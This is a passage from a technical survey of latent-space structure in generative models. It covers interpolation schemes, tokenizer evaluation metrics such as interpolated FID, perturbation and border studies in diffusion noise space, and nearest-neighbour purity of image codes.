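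Spherical and normalised interpolation give similar results between two random noise vectors. Such vectors are almost at right angles, so both methods follow the same arc at slightly different speeds. A quarter of the way along, spherical interpolation has turned by 22.5 degrees and normalised interpolation by 18.4, and their midpoints coincide. The choice of method matters when the endpoints are correlated. If two vectors of equal length are only 30 degrees apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is just 3% too short, but normalised interpolation, which is designed for independent endpoints, makes it 37% too long.

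The codes of an image tokenizer don't lie on a Gaussian shell, so there is no "right" length to restore.

### Sentences, chairs and known answers

The best-known early text interpolations come from Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They trained a VAE on sentences and decoded evenly spaced points between the latent codes of two sentences. The intermediate outputs were mostly grammatical, unlike those of a plain autoencoder, and adjacent sentences often shared a topic or structure.

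That result was interesting for 2015, but it rests on a handful of printed examples of only a few sentences each. Six years later, Li, Peng and Lin searched the latent spaces of text VAEs much more finely and showed that a grammatical sentence halfway between two others is not necessarily related to them.

Interpolations between faces or sentences are also hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the correct halfway point is. Mi, He and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* by using data with a known order. They rendered 20 chairs from 60 angles each and trained a VAE on the images without giving it the angles. They then encoded two views of one chair, blended the codes in the proportion that should produce a third view, decoded the blend and compared it with the true image. They did the same with photographs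 of 434 real chairs, and with a network of 661 physics papers that grew over ten years, where the blend should produce the network at an intermediate date.

The best interpolation formula depended on the data. On the rendered chairs, the pixel error was 0.133 for linear, 0.151 for spherical and 0.131 for normalised interpolation. Normalised interpolation also did best on the photographs, by a wider margin, but spherical interpolation did best on the citation network. Mi and colleagues could not clearly tell the methods apart by eye on the chair images, so a few strips of images would probably not have been enough to choose between them.

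All three had errors far above the achievable level. Mi and colleagues also trained a version with the angles, so that the decoded blend had to match the true intermediate view. With the same formula as before, the error fell from 0.131 to 0.056, and the chairs now faced the right way. So the ordinary VAE's halfway code often did not decode to the halfway view. Some of the improvement may come from sharper images rather than more accurate angles, because pixel error penalises both blur and wrong angles. Still, rotation is about the simplest kind of variation, and an ordinary VAE did not reliably lay it out along straight lines or arcs.

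### Between two texts, in 101 steps

Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, ran a denser test on modern text models. They took 100 random pairs of web texts, each 128 tokens long, and decoded 101 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the codes of each pair. They measured the perplexity of each decoded text with a separate language model, GPT-2 Large. They compared four latent spaces, all built on the same frozen language model, and used no diffusion steps, so the experiment tests only the autoencoder.

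All four curves coincide at the ends because every model reproduces real texts accurately. They differ in the middle, where peak perplexity was roughly three times lower for the space trained jointly with its diffusion model than for a space built the same way except that its encoder received no training signal from the diffusion model. Joint training is therefore very likely the cause of the lower peak.

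Perplexity measures only fluency. A fluent text about gardening would score well even if it lay halfway between two texts about football, and so would a bland or repetitive text. In the same paper, one setting with too much noise at the decoder's input produced texts with a perplexity of 38.1, well below the 66.3 of the setting that Meshchaninov and colleagues chose. But those texts had collapsed into repetition, and they scored 0.4 out of 100 for resemblance to real text, against 89.1 for the chosen setting.

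Smooth interpolation between texts is also only loosely related to generation quality. Of the four latent spaces, the raw hidden states of the frozen language model interpolated worst, clearly worse than the encoder trained without the diffusion signal. Yet diffusion models trained on those two spaces generated text about equally well, with perplexities of 149.7 and 152.3.

### Blending the codes of an image tokenizer

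The simplest experiment is to encode two images with Stable Diffusion's VAE, blend their latent codes and decode the result. Wang and Golland (2023), in *Interpolating between Images with Diffusion Models*, tried this on 26 pairs of images, including photographs, logos, cartoons and posters. They report that the method "completely fails to generate reasonable images", which they attribute to a poorly structured latent space.

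Their own method adds noise to both codes, blends them, and uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. With less than about 25% of the noising schedule, the result often looked like one picture laid transparently over the other, and with more than about 65%, it could differ greatly from both originals. Between those limits, there was enough noise for the model to produce a real intermediate picture, and enough of the originals remained to keep it related to them.

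Wang and Golland found the difference between linear and spherical blending "fairly mild", which seems to contradict the calculation above. The difference is probably small because they add the *same* noise to both codes. Averaging two identical noise vectors leaves the vector unchanged, so linear blending mostly avoids the norm problem.

Wang and Golland's image sequences are weaker evidence about the latent space than they appear, because much of their smoothness may come from other parts of the method. Wang and Golland tuned a text prompt to each image with 100 to 500 training steps and blended the prompts. They could also blend the subjects' poses, and generate several candidates per frame and keep the one that CLIP scored highest.

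They scored five schemes with two measures. FID compares the statistics of an image classifier's features for two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more similar. Perceptual path length is the sum of the feature distances between neighbouring frames, and is supposed to be low for a smooth sequence.

| Scheme | FID | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|
| Blend the clean codes, no denoising | 436 | 56 |
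| Blend noisy codes, then denoise | 179 | 172 |
| Blend partly denoised codes, step by step | 169 | 144 |
| The same, without shared noise | 199 | 133 |
| Add fresh shared noise at each blend, then denoise (their method) | 214 | 193 |

The scheme that produced no reasonable images had the best path length by a factor of more than two. All five sequences connect the same two pictures, so their total length can't be less than the direct distance between them. A murky fade takes a route close to the direct one. A sequence that passes through a real intermediate object, such as a figure that is half person and half mountain, takes a detour in feature space and so has a longer path.

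Perceptual path length made more sense in the GAN research it came from. There it measured the average change in the output over a tiny step at random points in the latent space, which estimates how much the generator stretches that space. It was meant to find sudden changes, and every frame came from the same generator. When it is summed over 17 frames, it can't detect that the frames themselves are bad.

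FID detected the failed scheme, but among the other four methods it ranked the one Wang and Golland preferred last. They conclude that current metrics can't measure interpolation quality. I would put less weight on their FID values than on the path lengths, because each FID value compares only two frames per pair with the input images, and FID is unreliable with so few images. Their preference is also based on their own judgement of the images, not a viewer study.

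MAETok, a newer tokenizer whose training is meant to give a better organised latent space, fails in the same way as Stable Diffusion's tokenizer. In *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images*, Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch (2026) found that its midpoints also decode to a blurry overlay of both pictures. They attribute this to ordinary training, which never supervises the decoder on points between codes.

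They then trained a version, InterpTok, that decodes mixtures of two codes during training. A second network compares each result with its two source images and penalises it for looking less real. Another part of the loss keeps the result at the right place between the sources by pushing $d_A/(d_A+d_B)$ towards the mixing ratio, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the result's pixel distances from the two reconstructions. A plain cross-fade meets this condition exactly, so the realism penalty is necessary, and gradual change in pixels is poor evidence of gradual change in content. InterpTok improved the quality of the in-between images more than threefold and reconstructed single images as well as before.

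### Interpolated FID

Interpolating between the codes of two unrelated photographs tests sparse regions of a tokenizer's latent space. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more local test, interpolated FID. For each image in a dataset, the method finds the image with the nearest code, averages the two codes and decodes the average. Interpolated FID is the FID between the decoded averages and the original images.

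Their reason for looking between neighbours comes from how diffusion models generate. For a finite training set, the ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training codes $z_i$, with weights

$$w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Near the end of sampling, $1-\alpha_t$ is small and only the closest codes have much weight. If the remaining noise has standard deviation 0.1, a code whose squared distance is 0.1 greater than that of a closer code gets less than 1% of the closer code's weight. Usually two codes dominate, and their average lies on the line between them. A model that matched the ideal denoiser would copy its training images. Real models don't match it exactly, and Xu and colleagues argue, with a proof for the two-code approximation, that samples from real models gather near such lines. A tokenizer whose decoder fails between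 neighbouring codes will therefore spoil many generated images.

The study tested the measure on 13 public tokenizers. For each tokenizer, it trained diffusion models of two sizes on ImageNet and compared several of the tokenizer's scores with the FID of the generated images. In the table, a positive correlation means that tokenizers with better scores led to better generated images.

| Score of the tokenizer | Correlation with generation FID, across four settings |
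|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy of reconstructions (PSNR) | −0.79 to −0.83 |
| LPIPS distance of reconstructions | −0.72 to −0.73 |
| FID of reconstructions | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| Interpolated FID | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Tokenizers that reconstructed images more accurately led to worse generators. Xu and colleagues explain that accurate reconstruction favours codes that are far apart, because the decoder can distinguish them more easily, and this leaves gaps between the codes.

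In the example images from tokenizers trained only for reconstruction, the nearest neighbour of a code often showed something quite different, and the average of the two decoded to an invalid picture. In tokenizers with extra training to help the diffusion model, the nearest neighbour usually had similar content and the average looked realistic. So whether the closest code has a similar meaning depends on the tokenizer, at least in these examples.

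However, interpolated FID doesn't measure whether a decoded midpoint resembles the two images it was interpolated from, because FID compares whole sets of images. If every average of two dogs decoded to a realistic lorry, and every average of two lorries to a realistic dog, interpolated FID would be excellent. The correlation may also depend on the choice of tokenizers. Zhong and colleagues found that the score worked very well within one family of tokenizers but was less stable across tokenizers with similar reconstruction quality. They suspect that the scores of such tokenizers differ too little.

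*Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) adapts interpolated FID to molecules by blending each code with one of its ten nearest neighbours that have the same number of atoms. It calculates the score from only the valid molecules. A latent space could therefore score well even if most midpoints decode to chemically impossible molecules, so the score needs to be reported with the share of valid midpoints.

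### Arcs through initial noise

Interpolation looks much better in a diffusion model's initial noise. In the 2020 paper that introduced DDIM, Song and colleagues drew two noise vectors, interpolated between them along an arc, and generated an image at each point. The images' high-level features changed gradually.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, interpolated between real photographs. They found the noise for each photograph by running DDIM in reverse for 249 of 250 steps, omitting the last step because it added visible artefacts. They then moved between the two noise vectors along the arc $\cos(\phi)\,z_1+\sin(\phi)\,z_2$, with $\phi$ going from 0 to 90 degrees. They published the resulting images but reported no score for them. They also blended the photographs' class labels along the arc, so part of the change in content came from the labels.

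A diffusion model is almost guaranteed to produce good images along such an arc. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussian vectors, every point on the arc has exactly the distribution of a fresh random draw, so the model makes a good picture there for the same reason it does from any random seed. Realism along the path is therefore informative for a VAE or a tokenizer, whose decoder may never have been trained on the points in between. For a diffusion model, it is almost no evidence of whether nearby noise vectors give similar images, which can only be judged by how much the image changes from frame to frame.

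### The right length is not enough

Norm correction fixes only a vector's length, and a vector of the right length can still fail to produce a proper image. *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models* (Bodin, Stere et al., 2024) tested a vector whose entries are all equal, scaled to the most likely length for Gaussian noise, which makes every entry about 1. Two Stable Diffusion models, one of them a flow matching model, failed to generate a proper image from it, but a random vector rescaled to exactly the same length worked.

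A latent vector's likelihood also doesn't reliably predict whether the model will produce a good output from it. The log-density of a standard Gaussian falls by half the squared length of the vector, so a vector of typical length with all entries equal is as likely as a typical draw, and the zero vector is far more likely than any draw the model will receive. Both give poor outputs. Methods that search for a path of likely lengths, such as the norm-aware optimisation that Bodin and colleagues review, therefore rule out some bad points but not all.

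Bodin and colleagues propose testing whether a noise vector's values, taken together, look Gaussian. They inverted 200 ImageNet photographs into noise vectors and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a vector's values with a Gaussian. With few inversion steps, most vectors failed by a wide margin. With more steps the results became realistic, but many vectors still failed even though they reproduced their photographs almost perfectly. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a vector is suitable for interpolation. When they kept only vectors that passed the test and reconstructed their photographs accurately, they avoided many of the low-quality interpolated images.

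The test depends only on the values in a vector, not their order, so shuffling them wouldn't change the result. Staniszewski and colleagues found that inverted vectors have correlations between neighbouring positions, and a vector with such correlations could still pass.

Bodin and colleagues give a simple transformation that returns any weighted combination of latent vectors to the Gaussian noise distribution, provided the original vectors came from it. Vectors obtained by inverting photographs tend not to meet this condition.

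Landolsi and Kahl inverted photographs of tree frogs to noise, averaged the noise from 2 to 96 photographs, and generated an image from each average. Without norm correction, the images washed out quickly as the number of photographs grew. With it, averages of a few photographs gave good images of frogs, but averages of many gave degenerate images.

The cause is a small bias $d$ that the inverted vectors share, so that each vector is $d+e_n$, where $e_n$ is random noise. Averaging $N$ of them shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt N$ and leaves $d$ unchanged. Restoring the normal length then multiplies everything by about $\sqrt N$, which returns the noise to its usual size and increases the bias to $\sqrt N\,d$. The bias grows nearly tenfold with 96 photographs and by a factor of 1.4 with two, so even the midpoint of an ordinary arc between two inverted photographs is slightly degraded.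 Landolsi and Kahl found that quality scores dropped long before the damage was easy to see.

Randomly drawn vectors don't show the effect. But Landolsi and Kahl still found it when they inverted slightly altered images that the model had generated, so unusual photographs can't be the explanation. Their remedy is to split each vector into its mean and the remainder, interpolate the means linearly, and apply the norm correction only to the remainder.

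Another experiment added a constant to some values in the top quarter of a latent grid, either in the initial noise or in the finished code just before decoding. Shifting the finished code changed only the matching part of the picture, and the effect was hardly noticeable until the shift was large. Shifting the initial noise gave it an unusual average, and the generated images were sensitive to this. The denoiser therefore seems more sensitive to these shifts than the tokenizer's decoder.

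### How much fits between two frames

The arc between two random noise vectors in Stable Diffusion v1 is about 201 units long, a quarter of a circle with radius 128. In an interpolation strip with ten steps, each step covers about 20 units. In the earlier example of indoor and outdoor scenes, nearly every noise vector had another within 2 units that produced the other kind of scene. Covering the arc in steps of 2 units would take about 100 images, and in steps of 0.1 units about 2,000, far more than published strips use.

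A strip can also look orderly while dissimilar images lie close by. In the version of that example where the sign of one coordinate determines whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, that coordinate changes sign at most once along a quarter-circle, and for half of all random pairs it doesn't change sign at all. The strip shows ten indoor scenes, or indoor scenes followed by outdoor ones, and nothing looks abrupt. Yet nearly every vector on the path has a close neighbour that gives the other kind of scene, in a direction the path doesn't follow.

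A path can also be uneven. Wang and Golland noticed that colour and brightness changed at a steady rate between frames, while style could change very quickly near one end, for example from real to cartoon eyes. Lobashev and colleagues choose a better path by following geodesics through noise space. Smooth Diffusion changes the model by adding a smoothness penalty during training, and the diffusion autoencoder of Preechakul and colleagues blends a separate semantic code along with the noise. These methods make the sequence between two chosen images more even, but learning what surrounds a single latent point requires stepping away from it in many directions.

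## Perturbation studies

Perturbation studies test local continuity directly. A researcher picks one latent point, adds a small displacement, generates an output from the new point and checks whether the content has changed. Repeating this with many displacements, and then with larger ones, shows how far one can move from a point that produces a cat, for example, before the output no longer shows a cat.

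How much a step in latent space changes the output depends on the step's size, its direction and where it starts. Researchers can step in random directions to see what typical neighbours look like, or search for the direction that changes the output most to find the least similar neighbour. The starting point matters because some points lie closer than others to a border between two kinds of content.

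### Ten perturbations of one cat

*Improved Immiscible Diffusion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents a way to speed up diffusion training by pairing each image with nearby noise, but it also tests whether ordinary models already tie each region of noise to particular images. Using an ordinary model with a deterministic sampler, Li and colleagues took an initial noise vector $z$ that produced a cat, drew ten independent Gaussian vectors $e$, and generated images from $z+We$ for three values of the weight $W$.

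The table's second column gives the step length as a share of the typical distance between two independent noise vectors. The third gives the share of random steps of that size that would switch the scene between indoor and outdoor in the earlier example, where a flat border divides noise space into equal indoor and outdoor halves.

| Weight $W$ | Length of step | Scene changes in the flat-border example | What happened to the cat |
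|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 3.2% | No noticeable difference in any of the ten images |
| 0.2 | 14% | 6.3% | Slight differences, for example in the background |
| 0.3 | 21% | 9.3% | A different object in a few images |

Even where the object changed, the new pictures kept visible similarities to the cat picture at the level of pixels.

Ten images per weight is a very small sample. Even if a quarter of all perturbations at $W=0.1$ changed the object, a sample of ten would contain no changed objects about 6% of the time. All the perturbations also started from the same vector, and Li and colleagues judged the results by eye.

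The formula also lengthens the vector, by 4.4% at $W=0.3$. This puts a vector of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, more than three standard deviations above the usual length. Some of the change at the largest weight may therefore come from the unusual length rather than the distance moved.

### Regions and borders in Stable Diffusion

Lobashev and colleagues generated far more images, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a deterministic 50-step sampler. They drew three random noise vectors and sampled points on the plane through them:

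$$z=z_0+\alpha(z_1-z_0)+\beta(z_2-z_0)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. They normalised each vector's length afterwards, generated 60,000 images on this slice of noise space, and then did the same for two more triples of vectors. Each image stands for a patch of the plane about 0.7 units wide, whereas the frames of a ten-step interpolation strip are about 20 units apart.

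They compared the images' CLIP features and fitted a metric that is large wherever the features change quickly. The slices consisted of separate regions, which they call phases, after the phases of matter. Content was stable inside a region, and the geodesics there were nearly straight. At the borders, the metric changed abruptly and the geodesics bent.

They then magnified a border between pictures of a mountain and pictures of a lion. Steps of only 0.00001 in $\alpha$ or $\beta$ still switched the output between the two, and mountains and lions were mixed together along the border. Further magnification showed similar patterns, so they describe the border as fractal. A step of 0.00001 is about 0.0018 units of noise space. Adding noise with $W=0.1$ in the same model would move the vector 12.8 units, about 7,000 times as far.

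The extreme sensitivity is better established than the fractal shape. The sampler is a finite chain of smooth operations, so at some magnification the border should look like an ordinary smooth surface, though rounding may hide this. Lobashev and colleagues put the limit of half-precision arithmetic at $10^{-8}$, but that is roughly the smallest positive number the format can represent. Near 1, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.001 apart, while a step of 0.00001 in $\alpha$ changes a typical coordinate by about 0.000014. If they stored the noise in half precision, most coordinates would not change and a few would change by far too much. That could produce lion images among the mountain images even along a smooth border. Differences the size of rounding errors would still be enough to change the subject of the picture.

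All three slices used the same prompt, "High quality picture, 4k, detailed". It doesn't specify a subject, so the noise determined whether the image showed a lion or a mountain. A prompt for a lion would probably remove this border, but borders between different poses or layouts could remain.

The measured metric did little to shorten paths between images. The table lists the average for each of three kinds of path, followed by the spread across paths. The pullback geodesics use the pullback of distance between CLIP features.

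| Measure | Geodesics from the fitted metric | Straight lines | Pullback geodesics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in CLIP features | 72.3 ± 4.0 | 73.6 ± 3.5 | 73.6 ± 4.4 |
| Perceptual path length | 3.12 ± 0.16 | 3.17 ± 0.23 | 3.19 ± 0.21 |
| Length in pixels (millions) | 2.77 ± 0.02 | 2.76 ± 0.03 | 2.74 ± 0.04 |
| Curvature | 0.37 ± 0.69 | 0 | 1.33 ± 0.53 |

The fitted geodesics are 1.8% shorter than straight lines when measured in CLIP features, but the spread is about three times that difference. Total length is also a poor test of whether a path avoids abrupt changes. Any path from a lion to a mountain has to cross the boundary between them, and the jump adds to the path's length wherever it happens.

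Adding a little fresh noise at each sampling step made the sharp borders disappear from the CLIP measurements. This is probably because a starting vector near a border now gives a lion on some runs and a mountain on others, and the proportion changes gradually across the border. Each image still shows one or the other.

Lobashev and colleagues also replaced CLIP with a network that learned to recover $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from each image's pixels. With this network, they found no borders even without added noise. But the network measures only whether it can tell two images apart, not how much they differ, so a switch from a mountain to a lion counts no more than a slight change of shade.

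### How much of noise space is near a border?

The results for the stable cat and the unstable lion are compatible if most noise vectors lie well inside a region and the borders between regions are thin. Moving a random vector in a random direction will then usually preserve the image's content, but even a tiny step can change the content if the vector is right beside a border. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of random seeds, cites earlier work in which slight perturbations of the noise greatly altered the images, as one would expect near a border.

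However, the description "well inside" holds only for random steps. As in the example of indoor and outdoor scenes, nearly every noise vector can have a close neighbour with different content in a direction that random steps rarely take. The share of noise vectors "near a border" can therefore be tiny or almost 100%, depending on whether one counts random neighbours or the neighbour whose output differs most.

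For the stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, gives an exact definition. Suppose the data fall into two classes, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that a partly denoised state $x$ will end up in the first class. The width of the border layer is the probability that a randomly drawn state satisfies

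$$\tfrac14<q(x)<\tfrac34$$

so it measures how many states are undecided, and not how thick the layer is in units of distance. With equally common classes, the width is close to 1 at the start of sampling, when the state is almost pure noise and contains almost no information about the result. It shrinks towards 0 as the noise disappears. *Generalization through variance* (2025) likewise defines boundary regions by uncertainty about the endpoint, and finds that they become smaller at lower noise levels.

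Bozorgnia also proves that, with a perfect denoiser, once a state is very likely to end in one class, its most likely class rarely changes. If a state has a 99% chance of ending as a cat, "cat" remains the most likely class for the rest of the run with a probability of at least 98%. If the two classes are well separated, the surface where they are equally likely is smooth rather than fractal at every noise level.

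Bozorgnia computed widths only for artificial data, such as two interlocking arcs. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent widths for a real image generator. In the two-cluster example, 2.3% of noise draws fall in the window between the clusters, but that figure depends on the chosen cluster width and doesn't apply to photographs.

To measure how often a perturbation changes an image's content, one could draw 1,000 noise vectors, perturb each one ten times at a fixed size, and count how often a classifier's label changes. This would take only 11,000 images, less than a fifth of the number in one of Lobashev and colleagues' slices. Repeating the test at several perturbation sizes and with ordinary prompts would show how quickly content is lost with distance from a typical vector.

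### The same noise in different models

Separately trained models offer some indirect evidence. Two diffusion models trained on the same data approximate the same ideal sampler with slightly different errors, so comparing their outputs for one noise vector is a little like perturbing the sampler instead of the noise. If these errors often pushed sampling paths across a boundary between different kinds of content, the models would often produce different content from the same noise.

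Different diffusion models mostly produce similar images from the same noise vector. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, training procedures and deterministic samplers. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 noise vectors and scored the similarity of the resulting images with a network designed to detect copied pictures. Even for the two least similar models, 70% of the image pairs passed the threshold for a close match. The other 30% can't be used to estimate the share of noise vectors near a border between subjects, because a pair can also fail when both images show the same subject and only the details differ.

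Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, likewise found that independently trained CIFAR-10 models produced nearly indistinguishable images from the same sequence of random noise.

Diffusion models trained on entirely different images can still produce similar outputs from the same noise. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained two architectures on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. Given the same noise, models trained on different sets produced images that were closer to each other than to their nearest training images, so they weren't reproducing memorised pictures. A linear formula that uses only the mean and covariance of the training pixels predicted much of the result. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that these statistics differed, the models' outputs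 were much less similar.

The linear formula also helps explain why Li and colleagues' images stayed similar in pixels after the object had changed. A linear map has no abrupt boundaries, so the part of the image it predicts, mostly coarse colour and layout, changes gradually as the noise changes. The abrupt changes must come from what the network learned beyond the mean and covariance.

Agreement between models at a single noise vector doesn't show that neighbouring vectors give similar images, since the models could all have borders in the same places. Zhang and colleagues therefore also generated images on a plane through three noise vectors, with 100 points along each axis, and labelled each image by the corner image it resembled most. Three models gave maps with very similar structures, and neighbouring points gave very similar images. The spacing between grid points was about 1% of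 the distance between two corners, which is much too coarse to show what happens at the scale of Lobashev and colleagues' magnified border.

VAEs and GANs showed no comparable agreement in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which fits the evidence that retraining a VAE can rearrange its codes. Image generators run diffusion inside a tokenizer's latent space, so two generators with separately trained tokenizers would probably not produce matching pictures from the same noise.

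Within one generator, the noise affects layout across prompts. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* compared 1,024 seeds across more than 22,000 prompts, using Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step model SDXL Turbo. A classifier could identify an image's seed with over 99.9% accuracy. Some seeds tended to produce grey or bordered images. With a fixed seed, an object such as a horse kept much the same position and size when the adjective in the prompt changed. However, consecutive seeds give unrelated noise vectors, so comparing them is not a perturbation study.

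### Samplers that add fresh noise

All these results depend on a deterministic sampler. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested a stochastic sampler on models trained on celebrity faces. They treated the starting noise and the noise sequence the sampler adds over its 250 steps as separate inputs, and changed one while holding the other fixed.

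Images that shared the added noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, and images that didn't had 0.02. With the same added noise, even different starting vectors gave nearly the same face, with a similarity of 0.89 compared with 0.93 for identical starting vectors. One starting vector can also give unrelated faces if the added noise differs. Distance between starting vectors barely predicts similarity here, because the added noise gradually replaces the sampler's initial noise.

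Emmerling and colleagues then replaced the added noise in one fifth of the steps at a time. The images changed least when they replaced the noise in the first or last fifth and most when they replaced it in the middle. Early in the run, the models moved toward a generic average face whatever the noise, and by the end the face was already fixed. But in a second test, with small models trained on 500 butterfly pictures each, replacing the noise in the first fifth changed the images at least as much as replacing it in the middle.

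*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* seems to contradict this, since switching seeds partway through sampling had no visible effect. But that test used DDIM, which in its deterministic form uses the seed only to generate the starting noise.

### Noising an image part of the way

Another kind of perturbation starts from a real image. Researchers add noise up to some step $t$, remove it with a diffusion model, and compare the result with the original. A larger $t$ perturbs the image more.

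*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) added noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, up to step $t$ of 1,000, then regenerated them with a diffusion model that receives no class label. It passed each original and its regenerated version through an image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. The similarity in early layers, which respond to edges and textures, fell smoothly as $t$ grew. The similarity of the final class scores stayed high and then dropped sharply near $t=500$.

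As noise increases, fine details therefore change before the class of the image does. A small amount of noise might alter a leopard's eyes, while a large amount turns the leopard into another animal. Some details survive even then. In one example, a photograph of a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

The drop may look more sudden than it is for some images, because the curves show the most common similarity value at each step, not the average. Even if photographs lost their class at different steps, the most common value would jump once the changed images outnumbered the unchanged ones.

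However, the content of individual images does seem to become fixed quickly. Georgiev and colleagues generated a picture of a horse, then resampled the rest of the run many times from each of its partly denoised states. The share of new images that showed a horse rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500. In a similar test on Stable Diffusion 2, features such as the colour of a woman's blouse also became fixed within short intervals, but at different times.

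These step numbers can mean different amounts of noise in other models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the class transition at about 60% to 70% of the way to pure noise, based on 344 images with 128 regenerated versions of each.

That estimate comes from a measure of whether parts of an image change together. Let $C_{ij}$ be the covariance between the amounts by which patches $i$ and $j$ change, computed over many regenerated versions. The susceptibility is

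$$\chi=\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}$$

$\chi$ is 1 if every patch changes independently and 10 if patches change in perfectly coordinated blocks of ten. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) predicted from a simple model of hierarchical data that $\chi$ would peak at the noise level where the class changes, since changing the class changes many patches at once and changing a detail affects only a few. They found this peak in ImageNet images and in text, where the noise consisted of masking words.

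*From Modes to Memories* (2026) offers an explanation based on repeated denoising at one fixed noise level. At very low noise, each training example attracts the images around it. At higher levels, these attractors merge into clusters of similar images, then into broader clusters, and finally into a single attractor near the average of the data. A slightly noised image of a leopard is therefore still in the leopard cluster, and denoising may turn it into a different leopard. With more noise, the leopard cluster has merged with those of other animals.

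Among the perturbation studies, this result best supports the idea that nearby points give similar outputs, because small displacements keep the class and change the details. But it applies to partly noised images, which still contain much of the original picture, while the initial noise contains almost none of it. The stochastic denoising also adds randomness, so part of the change doesn't come from the displacement.

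### Perturbing the input of a VAE

One can also run the test in reverse, by changing an image slightly and measuring how far its code moves. Khan and Storkey (2023) did this for VAEs trained on handwritten digits, clothing and faces in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*. They used the encoder's pullback metric, which measures how far the code moves for a small change in the input, and changed each image in the direction that moved its code most. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but their codes moved far enough for the decoder to produce clearly different pictures.

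Even if nearby codes always decode to similar images, similar images can have distant codes. A search for the nearest neighbours of one picture's code can therefore miss another picture that looks almost identical. But this is a worst case, since ordinary variation between photographs would rarely follow the direction that changes the code most.

Raising the KL weight made the codes move less but blurred the reconstructions. Khan and Storkey also tried blending pairs of training images and requiring the blend's code to match the blend of their codes, which reduced the sensitivity with less blur. Their KL weights ranged from 0.01 to 10, so the experiment doesn't directly test image tokenizers, whose weights are closer to 0.000001.

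## Nearest-neighbour, clustering and distance-correlation studies

The studies in this section take many separate latent points, usually the codes of real images, and check whether those that lie close together have similar content, whereas perturbation studies sample new points around a single one. They test neighbourhood structure and sometimes global order, and the results differ greatly between latent spaces. About one close neighbour in twenty has the same class label in Stable Diffusion's tokenizer, compared with more than nine in ten in an autoencoder whose encoder is a pretrained vision model.

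### Three tests on six pictures

Suppose an encoder turns each picture into a single number. Two pictures of dogs get 0 and 1, two of lorries get 4 and 5, and two of cats get 8 and 9.

Each picture's nearest neighbour has the same label, so neighbour purity is 100%. If the lorry at 4 moves to 2.4, its nearest neighbour becomes the dog at 1, while the other five pictures still match, and purity falls to 83%. The baseline is 20%, because a random choice among the other five pictures would match one time in five. Purity also depends on how many neighbours are counted. With two per picture, it could not exceed 50% here, because each picture has only one other of its kind.

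In a clustering test, such as the k-means experiment on handwritten digits, we compare the labels with the groups that an algorithm finds. For the six pictures, three groups match the labels perfectly. But a high clustering score requires each kind of picture to form one compact group, while high neighbour purity does not. If there were two more dogs at 20 and 21, purity would still be 100%, but the best three groups would split the dogs and merge the lorries with either the cats or the first two dogs.

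A distance-correlation test needs a measure of similarity from outside the latent space, such as people's ratings of how different two pictures are (last column).

| Pair | Average latent distance | Rated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of the same kind | 1 | 0 |
| Lorry and dog, or lorry and cat | 4 | 3 |
| Dog and cat | 8 | 1 |

A straight line fitted to all 15 pairs has an $R^2$ of 0.004, so latent distance explains 0.4% of the variation in the ratings. The same six points get perfect scores on the other two tests, purity and clustering. The lorries lie between the dogs and the cats, which puts the longer distances in the wrong order but does not affect those scores.

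### How often a neighbour has the same label

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 classes. For any photograph, 49 of the other 49,999 have the same label, so randomly chosen neighbours would have a purity of about 0.1%.

In *GAE*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder for generating 3D scenes and compared its codes with those of several others. They measured purity over the five nearest neighbours.

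| Latent space | Neighbour purity |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's tokenizer | 5.1% |
| Tokenizer of Wan2.1, a video generator | 8.4% |
| GAE, with 128 numbers per position | 49.8% |
| RAEv2, whose encoder is the frozen vision model DINOv3 | 93.2% |

The first two tokenizers learned mainly to reproduce pixels. Their low purity fits the description of such codes as "advanced pixels", since two photographs with the same layout and colours can show quite different things. RAEv2's high purity is unsurprising, because its codes are the features of a network that people already use to judge semantic similarity. Purity can also vary between layers of one network. Lu and colleagues measured 35.3% for features from one layer of a 3D vision model and 5.4% for those from another.

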